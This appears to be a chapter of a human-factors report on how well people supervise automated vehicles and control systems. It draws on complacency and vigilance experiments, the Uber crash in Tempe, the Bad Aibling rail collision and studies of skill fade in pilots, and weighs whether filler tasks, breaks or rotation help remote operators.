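Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied it with a cockpit-like computer test of the kind described earlier. People used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer monitored four gauges. The computer corrected most faults itself. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press the right key. A green "OK" light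 stayed on during missed faults, so the pointer was the only sign of them.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 people do this for two hours in total, in ten-minute blocks with 16 faults each. For one group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

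People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap grew over time. Their results did not differ significantly whether the computer missed two faults in each block or seven. The researchers think people decide early how well a device works, and steady performance gives them no reason to change their minds. If so, people may neglect even a rather unreliable machine, as long as its reliability stays constant.

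For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation, so people had to catch every fault themselves. The group with the unvarying computer improved but still did worse than the other group.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a fuller account of this research, covers 40 people and adds a comparison with monitoring alone. When people only watched the gauges, with no joystick or fuel pumps to attend to, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They were therefore able to monitor the gauges well, but neglected them when they had other work. The sessions lasted only half an hour, though, and people who do nothing but watch also tend to get worse over time.

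"Complacency" may be an unfair name for some of this neglect. The researchers had told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that people must catch whatever it missed. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, but they may have made everyone look at the gauges less. An employer sends much the same message by giving an operator dispatching work because "the buses look after themselves."

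In another experiment in the 1992 report, people generally did better at two tasks when the computer took over a third. But afterwards they reported only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities that the researchers had built into the automated task, depending on which task was automated. Some people may have noticed an irregularity and forgotten it, since the researchers did not ask after every block.

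In these experiments, the computer failed at least twice every ten minutes, much more often than real automation does. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash described below, and concluded that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Parasuraman found that the level of reliability made no difference, but this doesn't contradict the NTSB's conclusion, because even his better computer missed one fault in eight. The NTSB also cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship, so professional experience evidently doesn't prevent it.

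A supervisor who pays less attention to a better machine may still oversee a safer service. In the table's invented example, an improved vehicle makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the original.

| Vehicle and supervisor | Mistakes in 10,000 trips | Share the supervisor catches | Mistakes nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicle, attentive supervisor | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Improved vehicle, attentive supervisor | 10 | 90% | 1 |
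| Improved vehicle, complacent supervisor | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Original vehicle, supervisor with another task | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Complacency offsets much of the benefit of the improved vehicle in this example, but the service is still twice as safe as before. An additional task doesn't improve the vehicle, so nothing offsets the mistakes that the supervisor misses because of it. If the supervisor catches 50% of the vehicle's mistakes instead of 90%, five times as many get through.

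### Losing track when the automation decides

People learn about a situation partly by acting in it. A driver who steers has to look at the road, and someone who plans a route around an obstacle has to work out what the obstacle is. When automation does the steering and planning, the supervisor can still look and think, but no longer has to. Researchers call a supervisor who loses track in this way "out of the loop", a problem Endsley and Kiris examined in 1995.

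If this is right, more automation should make routine work better and easier, but leave people worse off when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to how tall trees fall harder than short ones. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that each compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

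The meta-analysis measured the trade-off with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked, and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation. Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. The correlations therefore show the direction of the trade-off, but not how many more events people miss.

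Much of the harm seemed to come when automation went from only interpreting information to also choosing an action. Among studies that spanned this step, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The exact figure deserves little confidence, because only six studies spanned the step and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation for the harm is that people who have to choose an action themselves must first understand the situation.

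Remote assistance can also involve approving a suggested action, as in the German shuttle experiment, where each request came with one. An operator who has approved a hundred sensible suggestions may approve the next without studying the scene, and this is more tempting when the operator is also on the phone with a passenger.

Most of the people in the 18 studies were students or other novices. The results were quite different in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures or significantly reduce their workload.

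The two researchers had already argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that existing experiments were a doubtful basis for designing complex workplaces. They concluded from the nuclear study that the trade-off is of little use to designers of such systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not really tested the trade-off, which concerns cases where the automation itself stops working or gives wrong advice. The automation in the experiment was a computer system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief equipment. In the failures the crews faced, a valve did not close but the computer system kept working properly, so it might well have helped them manage the fault.

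This objection is strong. The reply also points out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate loss, with eight crews for each order of conditions.

The researchers tested awareness by checking whether crews knew which plant measurements were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a remote operator might know that it's important to watch for pedestrians near a stopped bus but not have seen a pedestrian behind it.

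The reply is less convincing about the crews' opinions. Crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. However, people are poor judges of what they have failed to notice, and the crews' measured performance did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators, and they consider the question open for complex work.

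For remote operation, the two sides are mostly describing different events. When a vehicle correctly reports that a parked van is blocking its lane, the automation is working and the problem is elsewhere, as it was with the nuclear valve. The nuclear study gives some reason to think that trained people can handle such problems well even with a lot of automated help, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about a vehicle that mistakes a flooded road for a dry one and keeps driving.

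### Doing something else until the car needs a driver

Car drivers are the easiest supervisors to study, because many already supervise automation on public roads. Some systems require the driver to watch all the time. More advanced ones let the driver do other things until the car sends a takeover request.

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) describes a road study in which drivers who were used to adaptive cruise control did more secondary tasks with automation on than when driving manually, especially at low speeds. Drivers without that experience did not. In another study, drivers used a Volvo that required constant supervision. Those with experience of the system looked at the road for shorter periods than newcomers did. They also looked longer at a visual secondary task, particularly when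 the automation was on. But drivers made more errors on that task with automation than without it.

An experiment by Stapel and colleagues may help explain this. Sixteen people drove a Tesla on Dutch motorways, sometimes by hand and sometimes supervising the automation, while responding to sounds. People respond more slowly when they have less mental capacity to spare. Tesla owners felt that supervising was less work than driving, and newcomers felt that it was about the same. Yet response times indicated a higher mental load with automation than without it, especially in complicated traffic. The researchers conclude that drivers underestimate how demanding attentive monitoring is. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 16 people, but a supervisor's feeling that they have capacity to spare is not enough to justify giving them more work.

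How another task affects a takeover depends partly on whether it occupies the driver's eyes and hands. *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University (Pandey, 2021), describes a simulator study that used a verbal task, which left drivers' eyes and hands free, unlike the tablet that delayed the remote truck drivers. The verbal task had no effect on how long drivers in the simulator took to take over, but it slightly reduced the quality of their driving when they did, so a company that only timed its operators might miss its effect. Heavy traffic had a larger effect, making takeovers slower and poorer.

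In the experiments that Pandey reviews, drivers did best with requests that combined sound, a visual signal and vibration, and worst with a visual signal alone. Someone who is reading or watching something else can easily overlook a purely visual request.

Takeover times measured in a simulator are hard to apply elsewhere. Stapel and colleagues cite a comparison in which drivers on a real road regained control about 1.5 seconds faster than drivers in a simulator, when neither group was in danger. Only the road drivers had experience with automation, so their faster times could be due to either the setting or their experience.

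Pandey tested whether drivers could follow the traffic without giving up the other task. People played Fruit Ninja, a game about slicing flying fruit by swiping the screen, while a simulated car drove itself. Some wore a device that vibrated to indicate what was happening on the road. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly than players without the vibrations, and scored about as well in the game.

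They also looked up at the road less often. Like the guided requests in the train experiment, vibrations can draw attention only to what the software has detected. A driver who seldom looks up is less likely to notice a pedestrian the software hasn't detected. Everyone in the experiment played the game, so the results don't show whether the vibrations made drivers as aware as those who only watch the road.

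The results for takeover times apply most directly to remote driving, particularly when a moving vehicle hands over control with ten seconds' notice. A remote driver may need longer than someone in the car, who already knows which vehicle needs a driver and can feel its speed. Remote assistance often has no deadline, so a short delay seldom matters much, but a poorer decision still does. For example, an operator who is half listening to a caller could overlook a cyclist in front of the bus, however long they take to decide.

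Takeover studies are of little help in understanding remote monitoring, which involves no takeover request. A remote operator who must catch mistakes that a moving vehicle doesn't detect has a task more like watching the gauges in Parasuraman's study, and may have only seconds to act.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles per hour struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The employee supervising the car from the driver's seat had a television show streaming on her phone.

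Uber had previously put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and made notes, or "tags", about unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

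The remaining operator had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, tag unusual events, and take control in an emergency. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. Even so, NTSB noted that the operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it.

The operator had completed three weeks of training and had supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times in all. She had also received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

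A camera in the car recorded where the supervisor was looking. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

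The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for a second to avoid false alarms, so it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

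The system reported no fault during the trip, and every part that could have alerted the operator was working as designed. This made it especially important for the operator to watch the road. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from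 a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

In its findings, NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one, taken away a safeguard, and made the company's poor oversight more harmful, but it did not include the removal in its statement of probable cause. A second person might have seen the woman or reminded the operator to watch the road. But the investigators did not conclude that a second person would have prevented the crash, and a colleague focused on a laptop might have missed her too.

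The tagging duty did not cause the distraction. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The crash is therefore poor evidence that an assigned additional task makes a supervisor miss events. It is better evidence about tasks that supervisors choose for themselves, and about what an employer can overlook when it combines two jobs. Uber was probably right that one person had time for both sets of duties, but it overlooked the value of having a second person in the car to keep watch and object to the phone.

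The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency and her 26.5-second look away as a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both may be true, since she could have learned over 73 trips that looking away usually had no consequences. But no one can tell from the recordings whether she trusted the car, was bored or just wanted to watch the show.

Like her, other Uber operators broke the company's ban on phones. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Those few checks still caught 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

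When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and gave the tagging back to the passenger. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person behind the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also limited work in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

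## Can an additional task help a supervisor who has too little to do?

A limit on time behind the wheel makes sense because people who watch for rare events notice fewer of them as the watch goes on. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this vigilance decrement in 1948 with a task that imitated the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. It did so only 12 times in half an hour. People missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came early. They got worse even though they had instructions and motivation to do well, as Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*

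An employer might conclude that an operator with some calls to answer is safer than one who has spent three hours watching buses that need no help. People who work in control rooms take the problem of too little work seriously. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warned that too little work can be as harmful as too much in air traffic control, and noted that controllers also make errors when traffic is of low to moderate complexity. Those errors don't prove that quiet periods are more dangerous, because controllers may spend more hours in them.

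### Tired attention or a wandering mind?

The vigilance decrement has two main explanations. One is that watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than it recovers. The other is that watching is so dull that attention drifts elsewhere.

The second explanation leaves open whether real jobs are as dull as watching a clock face. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two views. The psychologist Peter Hancock attributes the decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people, give them no sense of control, and may not resemble real workplaces. Joel Warm and his colleagues expect the decrement wherever automation turns an active operator into a monitor, however good the display. They also found it in a drone simulation, so it isn't limited to clock faces.

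The two explanations predict opposite effects from an additional task. Suppose an operator has watched twelve quiet buses for an hour, and the employer adds simple questions from passengers. If watching has worn out the operator's attention, the questions will wear it out further, and the operator will miss more problems. If the operator's mind has wandered, the questions may keep them awake and at the desk, though not necessarily looking at the buses. A break should help under either explanation, so finding that it does can't show which one is right.

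Cabrall and colleagues describe two further ideas. Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that mental capacity shrinks when a task demands little, which would be another reason to give supervisors a moderate amount of extra work. Broadbent and Gregory suggested in 1965 that people on a long watch become less willing to report a doubtful signal. If so, rewarding people for reporting doubtful signals would help more than giving them another task.

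More than one of these explanations may be correct. The Tesla drivers described earlier had a higher mental load when supervising than when driving, which fits the idea that watching is hard work. The people in the next experiment behaved more as though they were bored.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles on a four-hour military mission. The vehicles searched for targets and followed them largely by themselves. People had to review the computer's plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, identify targets and approve attacks. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives fuller data on what appears to be the same experiment. The 30 participants worked three to a room and could talk, eat, read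 and use their phones.

The mission required participants to work for only 1.9% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They worked for 11.4% of the time because they ordered extra searches and revised plans without being asked. The group with a review every 10 minutes had more required work than the group with one every 30 minutes, but all the groups were about equally busy.

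Video recordings show that people gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time. For another 22%, they kept their eyes on the screen while doing something else, such as eating or talking. They ignored the mission for the remaining 44%, mostly to read, do homework or use their phones. Full attention declined over the first hours and then levelled off, but people generally reacted faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, perhaps because they had more practice.

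The best performer concentrated fully on the mission 75% of the time and ignored it 12% of the time. The second-best, who scored 1% lower, spent about two hours in a political debate, often with his back to the screen. But he turned to the mission about 42 times an hour during the debate. Whenever he did, his debating partner turned to a project on her laptop, and she was not among the eight best performers. Two of those eight ignored the mission about 70% of the time.

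MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment can't show this, because everyone had access to the same distractions. People who paid more attention also tended to score higher, though the association narrowly missed statistical significance. The second-best performer shows that a person can do well while often looking away, but he might have done even better without the distraction.

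In the same article, Cummings suggests that occasional busywork may help keep operators engaged. The best support for this is that busier participants found and destroyed targets faster. But they were busy with extra searches and plans for the mission, which could have improved their results directly even without making them more alert. Unrelated work, such as paperwork for another department, would not have this direct benefit.

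Even this extra work had drawbacks. For each additional percentage point of time that people spent working, the share of time that the vehicles tracked their targets fell by 0.64 percentage points, probably because people kept interrupting software that worked well alone. Busier people also answered questions about the mission less accurately. The Coventry participants who intervened needlessly when they had only three cars may also have been making work for themselves.

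The second-best performer's habit inspired a follow-up experiment. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave nine people two four-hour sessions in the same simulation. In one session, chimes reminded them to check on the mission, more often at some times than at others.

The chimes had no overall benefit, and they confused some people who were already watching. This group hardly needed reminders, since its members ignored the mission only 12% of the time. The chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, who paid more attention when they came more often and scored above the group's average with them. But he scored higher in the session without chimes, which was his second, and one person's results can't separate the effect of the chimes from that of practice. The difference between the two groups, who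 did much the same undemanding work, suggests that not every supervisor with little to do is bored.

### Phones and books in a reactor control room

In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu ran a better test of whether distractions help, because half of their participants had no phones, books or internet. The 36 participants, none with nuclear power experience, each monitored a simulated reactor for four hours. A single alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and they had to follow written procedures to clear it. The table shows how many succeeded, with six people in each combination of alarm time and access to distractions.

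| Time of the alarm | Without phones, books or internet | With phones, books and internet |
|---|---|---|
| After 1.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| After 2.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| After 3.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The difference between the totals is statistically significant. If having something else to do had protected people against boredom, it should have helped most late in the session, but people with distractions did worse then. But the late figures exaggerate the effect of a long watch, because people with the last alarm had at most 30 minutes to clear it before the experiment ended, and the average time among everyone who succeeded was 51 minutes.

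The reason the phones and books did harm is less clear. People without them also let their attention wander to other parts of the laboratory, and how much attention someone had paid before the alarm didn't predict whether they would clear it. Perhaps the distractions did harm after the alarm, while people were working through a long and confusing procedure.

Both groups also had small assigned duties, such as copying readings every half-hour and answering a question every 20 minutes. These duties resemble the filler tasks an employer might choose more closely than a phone does. Since everyone had them, the experiment can't show whether they helped.

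### Staying alert and recognising the problem

An additional task can make monitoring less tedious without improving the supervisor's performance. In the studies described earlier, the calculations made rail signalling less monotonous but did not clearly improve detection, and the verbal task slightly worsened drivers' takeovers. The search task made participants in the remote-train study slightly more aware of the scene but worse at recognising why the train needed help.

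None of these experiments shows that a filler task helps people recognise the event that matters. This is a serious gap, because feeling more alert is useful only if it helps operators notice the faulty brake or understand why the bus has stopped. An employer who only asked operators how bored they were could easily approve a task that made them worse at both.

Also, a filler task can help only after performance has begun to fall. People in Parasuraman's experiments monitored the gauges well for half an hour when they had no other work, so adding a task at the start of a watch would worsen monitoring while it was still good. The task would have to start later and do less harm than the boredom it replaced.

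A filler task is easiest to justify when vehicles reliably alert the operator that they need help and can wait safely for a few seconds, and when the task comes in short pieces that the operator can drop immediately. Tasks such as checking each bus's cameras and recording what they show are more promising than unrelated work because they at least make the operator look at the vehicles, as the second-best drone supervisor did in frequent checks. If the operator has to catch mistakes that the vehicles don't report, the evidence weighs against any task that draws their eyes or thoughts away.

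### The phone game at Bad Aibling

The train controller at Bad Aibling passed the time by playing an online game on his phone. Prosecutors said he had played for "an extended period of time" until shortly before the collision, according to AP's *German train dispatcher used phone before crash*. They also said he had broken a ban by playing, according to The Local's *'Gaming' dispatcher charged for deadly Munich train crash*. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for involuntary manslaughter and bodily harm. He had admitted to a series of errors, including playing the game, DW reported in *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time* (2016).

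The official accident report, BEU's *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), describes a longer chain of mistakes. Two trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, the next station along a single-track line. The controller cleared the train at Kolbermoor to continue towards Bad Aibling too early, probably at about 6:29 a.m., and then forgot he had done so. When he tried to send the other train out of Bad Aibling, the safety system correctly kept that train's signal at stop, because he had already given the track to the first train.

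He took this for a fault. He skipped the required checks and used a substitute signal, which allows a train to pass a signal at stop. He did the same at a second signal at 6:45. The other train left Kolbermoor at the same time. He realised his mistake and made an emergency call at 6:46:20, but he pressed the wrong button, and the call went to track workers and neighbouring controllers instead of the train drivers. The trains collided 42 seconds later. The investigators found it reasonably likely that the right call would have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

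They could not determine whether he would have cleared the first train early, or forgotten it, without the phone. The control panel did little to help him remember. A strip of yellow lights came on when he cleared a train on the line to the station on the other side of Bad Aibling, but the strip for the line where the trains collided stayed dark.

Pachl (2019), a professor of railway engineering, agrees in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* that the game distracted the controller but argues that the court paid too little attention to these other causes. He thinks a suitable workload would discourage phone use more than a ban would. He argues that employers can hardly enforce a ban and that people's minds also wander without a phone. As evidence, he notes that recent German accidents caused by controllers' errors nearly always happened at small, rather boring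 posts.

Boredom may have caused some of these accidents, but small posts may also have older equipment. The signalling at Bad Aibling dated from 1977 and lacked indicators showing which direction of travel the controller had authorised on the single track. It is hard to tell how many of the accidents boredom caused without comparing quiet and busy posts with similar equipment.

If the controller had been doing an assigned task instead of playing secretly, the employer could have required him to stop as soon as a signal failed to clear. But an assigned task could also have made him forget the first train. A panel that showed clearly which train had the track would have helped in either case.

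BEU recommended that training use more simulators and cover underload, new media and distraction. Such training addresses both secret game-playing and the conditions that tempt people to do it, but it doesn't by itself give a controller more to do on a quiet morning.

### Breaks, rotation and taking back control

A break is a simpler remedy than a filler task, and Mackworth's results support it. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed close to its level in the first half-hour. Thornburg and colleagues also suggest shorter shifts or frequent breaks for control-room staff, but they didn't test either. Unlike a filler task, a break requires someone else to watch in the meantime.

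Rotation could reduce that cost. Suppose two operators each watch ten buses and answer passenger calls. They could instead take turns, with one watching all 20 buses for half an hour while the other answers all the calls. The employer would still pay only two people, but the person on watch would have twice as many buses, which may be too many if the buses don't reliably alert the operator when they need help. Each change of roles would also require a handover, and half an hour of difficult calls might not restore attention as well as a rest.

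Another option is to give supervisors some of the work that the automation normally does. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people monitored better after a period of manual control. In another experiment, control switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car better when the car handed over control at fixed intervals than when the handover depended on how long they had looked away from the road.

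A remote operator could likewise drive one shuttle around the depot at a fixed time each hour. A colleague would have to watch the other shuttles meanwhile.

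## Does skill at routine tasks carry over to new or complex situations?

An hourly drive around the depot would keep a remote operator in practice at steering, but it would do little to prepare them for difficult requests, where the hard part is usually working out what has happened. An employer who sees an experienced operator clear a stopped bus while chatting with a passenger might overestimate how much attention the operator can spare in other situations. The operator may have attention to spare during a request they have answered hundreds of times, but not during one that nobody in the control centre has seen before.

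### How a task becomes automatic

In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) traced how four people learned to search for letters. In each trial, they memorised four consonants. They then saw 20 pairs of consonants, each pair for a fifth of a second, and had to respond if one of the four appeared. The letters to look for always came from one part of the alphabet, such as B to L, and those to ignore from another.

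At first, people found just over half of the targets and had to keep repeating the four letters to themselves. After about 600 trials, they were no longer aware of doing this. After 1,500, they found about 90% of the targets, and false alarms had fallen from about 12% to 3%. Shiffrin and Schneider call the early method controlled search, in which people compare letters one at a time and have to concentrate. Automatic detection then replaced it, and targets attracted attention by themselves. By the end of this training, people found about 82% of targets when each pair appeared for only 120 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per pair to do as well.

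This depends on a consistent rule. In related experiments, a letter that people had to find in one trial could be one to ignore in the next. People then did much worse when they had more letters to remember and look through, whereas under a consistent rule the number of letters hardly mattered. Practice may not fully explain this, since a later study found the same advantage for consistent rules without extensive training.

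After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two sets of letters, so people had to ignore the ones they had learned to find. They knew about the swap, but their hit rate fell well below that of complete beginners. They had needed about 900 trials to reach 90% before the swap, and needed about 2,100 to reach it again afterward.

The reversal was tested on four people looking for letters, which is very different from working in a control centre, but it suggests a risk with software updates. If an amber border has meant a harmless stop for a year and an update makes it the signal for a fault, the most experienced operators might overlook more faults than new operators would, even after reading the notice about the change.

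### Practising two tasks together

Practice can also make it easier to do two things at once. In 1976, the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two students read short stories while writing down dictated words. At first, the students read much more slowly than usual. After about six weeks of daily practice, they read at their normal speed and understood the stories as well as before. With more practice, they could write down each word's category instead of the word itself.

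In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) used much simpler tasks. People pressed a key to show where a symbol appeared and spoke a response to a tone. After moderate practice, at least some of them did both tasks together almost as well as separately. In a more recent experiment described by Carrier Management (2026), people practiced judging the size of a circle and the pitch of a sound at the same time for up to 12 days, and kept getting faster.

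People may still choose only one response at a time despite these results, because practice makes each choice quicker and two very quick choices may no longer overlap. Suppose it takes 100 milliseconds to see a symbol and 50 to choose the key, while recognising the tone takes 160. The person has chosen the key after 150 milliseconds, just before they need to choose a response to the tone, so neither response is delayed. One mathematical analysis found that the expected delay for such practised tasks would often be less than 10 milliseconds even with this limit. Two experiments, designed to remove features that might have hidden the interference, found a small but significant delay.

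In the same example, changing one task can bring the delay back. If a new rule makes choosing the key take 300 milliseconds instead of 50, the person is busy with that choice until 400 milliseconds have passed. The decision about the tone then has to wait 240 milliseconds, even though the tone task is the same and the person is just as practised at it.

Smaller changes to a task may not harm performance. In a follow-up to the dictation study, most students who had practised with short stories also managed to read encyclopedia articles while taking dictation. The articles were new, but the students were still reading and writing in the way they had practised. Similarly, an operator who has learned to answer timetable questions while clearing buses could probably cope with a new timetable, but a passenger's report of smoke on board would require a different kind of thought.

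### The same alert at two different scenes

In 1983, the engineer Jens Rasmussen described three levels at which people control a system. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly with little conscious attention, like steering along a familiar road. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. When no rule fits, people need knowledge-based behaviour, in which they reason from their goals and their understanding of how the system works. This reasoning is slow and takes up most of their attention.

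When a shuttle sends an obstacle alert because of the puddle described earlier, an operator who has often seen this recognises the reflections and gives clearance. This is rule-based behaviour, with some skill-based handling of the screen, and it might leave the operator enough attention for a simple phone call.

Suppose the same shuttle sends the same alert near a burning building. Water from the fire engines covers the road and reflects the houses. A hose lies across the lane, and a firefighter is waving. The operator has to work out whether the firefighter wants the shuttle to come forward or go back, and whether its wheels would damage the hose. Another fire engine may need the space behind the shuttle. The passengers want to know what is happening, and the operator may have to call the fire service, which is busy. The operator can hardly continue another conversation meanwhile.

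The operator also has to notice that the rule no longer applies. In Rasmussen's terms, the alert at the puddle is a sign, which triggers a familiar response. At the fire, the operator should treat the alert as a symbol, which is information to reason about. But the screen shows the same words, with a picture of a wet road and houses. An operator who is half listening to a caller could mistake the scene for another puddle and quickly clear the shuttle.

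Even if the operator notices, a few hard requests can cause long waits for other vehicles. Suppose one operator looks after 20 vehicles that each ask for help at random times, once an hour on average, and every request takes 40 seconds. The operator is busy 22% of the time, and a vehicle waits about 6 seconds on average. If one request in 20 is like the fire and takes ten minutes, the operator is busy only 38% of the time, but the average wait rises to 87 seconds. An employer who calculated spare time from the usual 40 seconds would underestimate these waits.

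### Fewer easy requests, less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors tend to end up with the hard cases. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. These people have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine operation, but they have had less practice because the automation does the routine work. Bainbridge also pointed out that someone who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation before making a good decision. The most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may therefore require the most investment in training.

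In the example above, a software update might enable the vehicles to recognise puddles and handle all the other easy requests. The operator would then get one request an hour, always a hard one, and would be busy only 17% of the time. If the employer filled the spare time by giving the operator 45 vehicles, utilisation would return to about 38%, but the average wait would be three minutes. The operator would also no longer get the easy requests that kept the screens and procedures familiar.

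The update would still help most passengers, because their buses would no longer stop at puddles. Bainbridge's argument is about the supervisors, who would still have to handle the problems the update doesn't fix.

### Which skills fade?

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that guides manual steering switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

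Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the radio equipment and fly to the beacon. But seven misjudged where to break off the landing by at least two nautical miles, three descended below the permitted height, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

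The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the other 11. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in these failures than those who did not, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

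Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that found a similar pattern in people who had stopped flying altogether. After four months, they still handled the controls well but had forgotten much of the thinking that flying requires.

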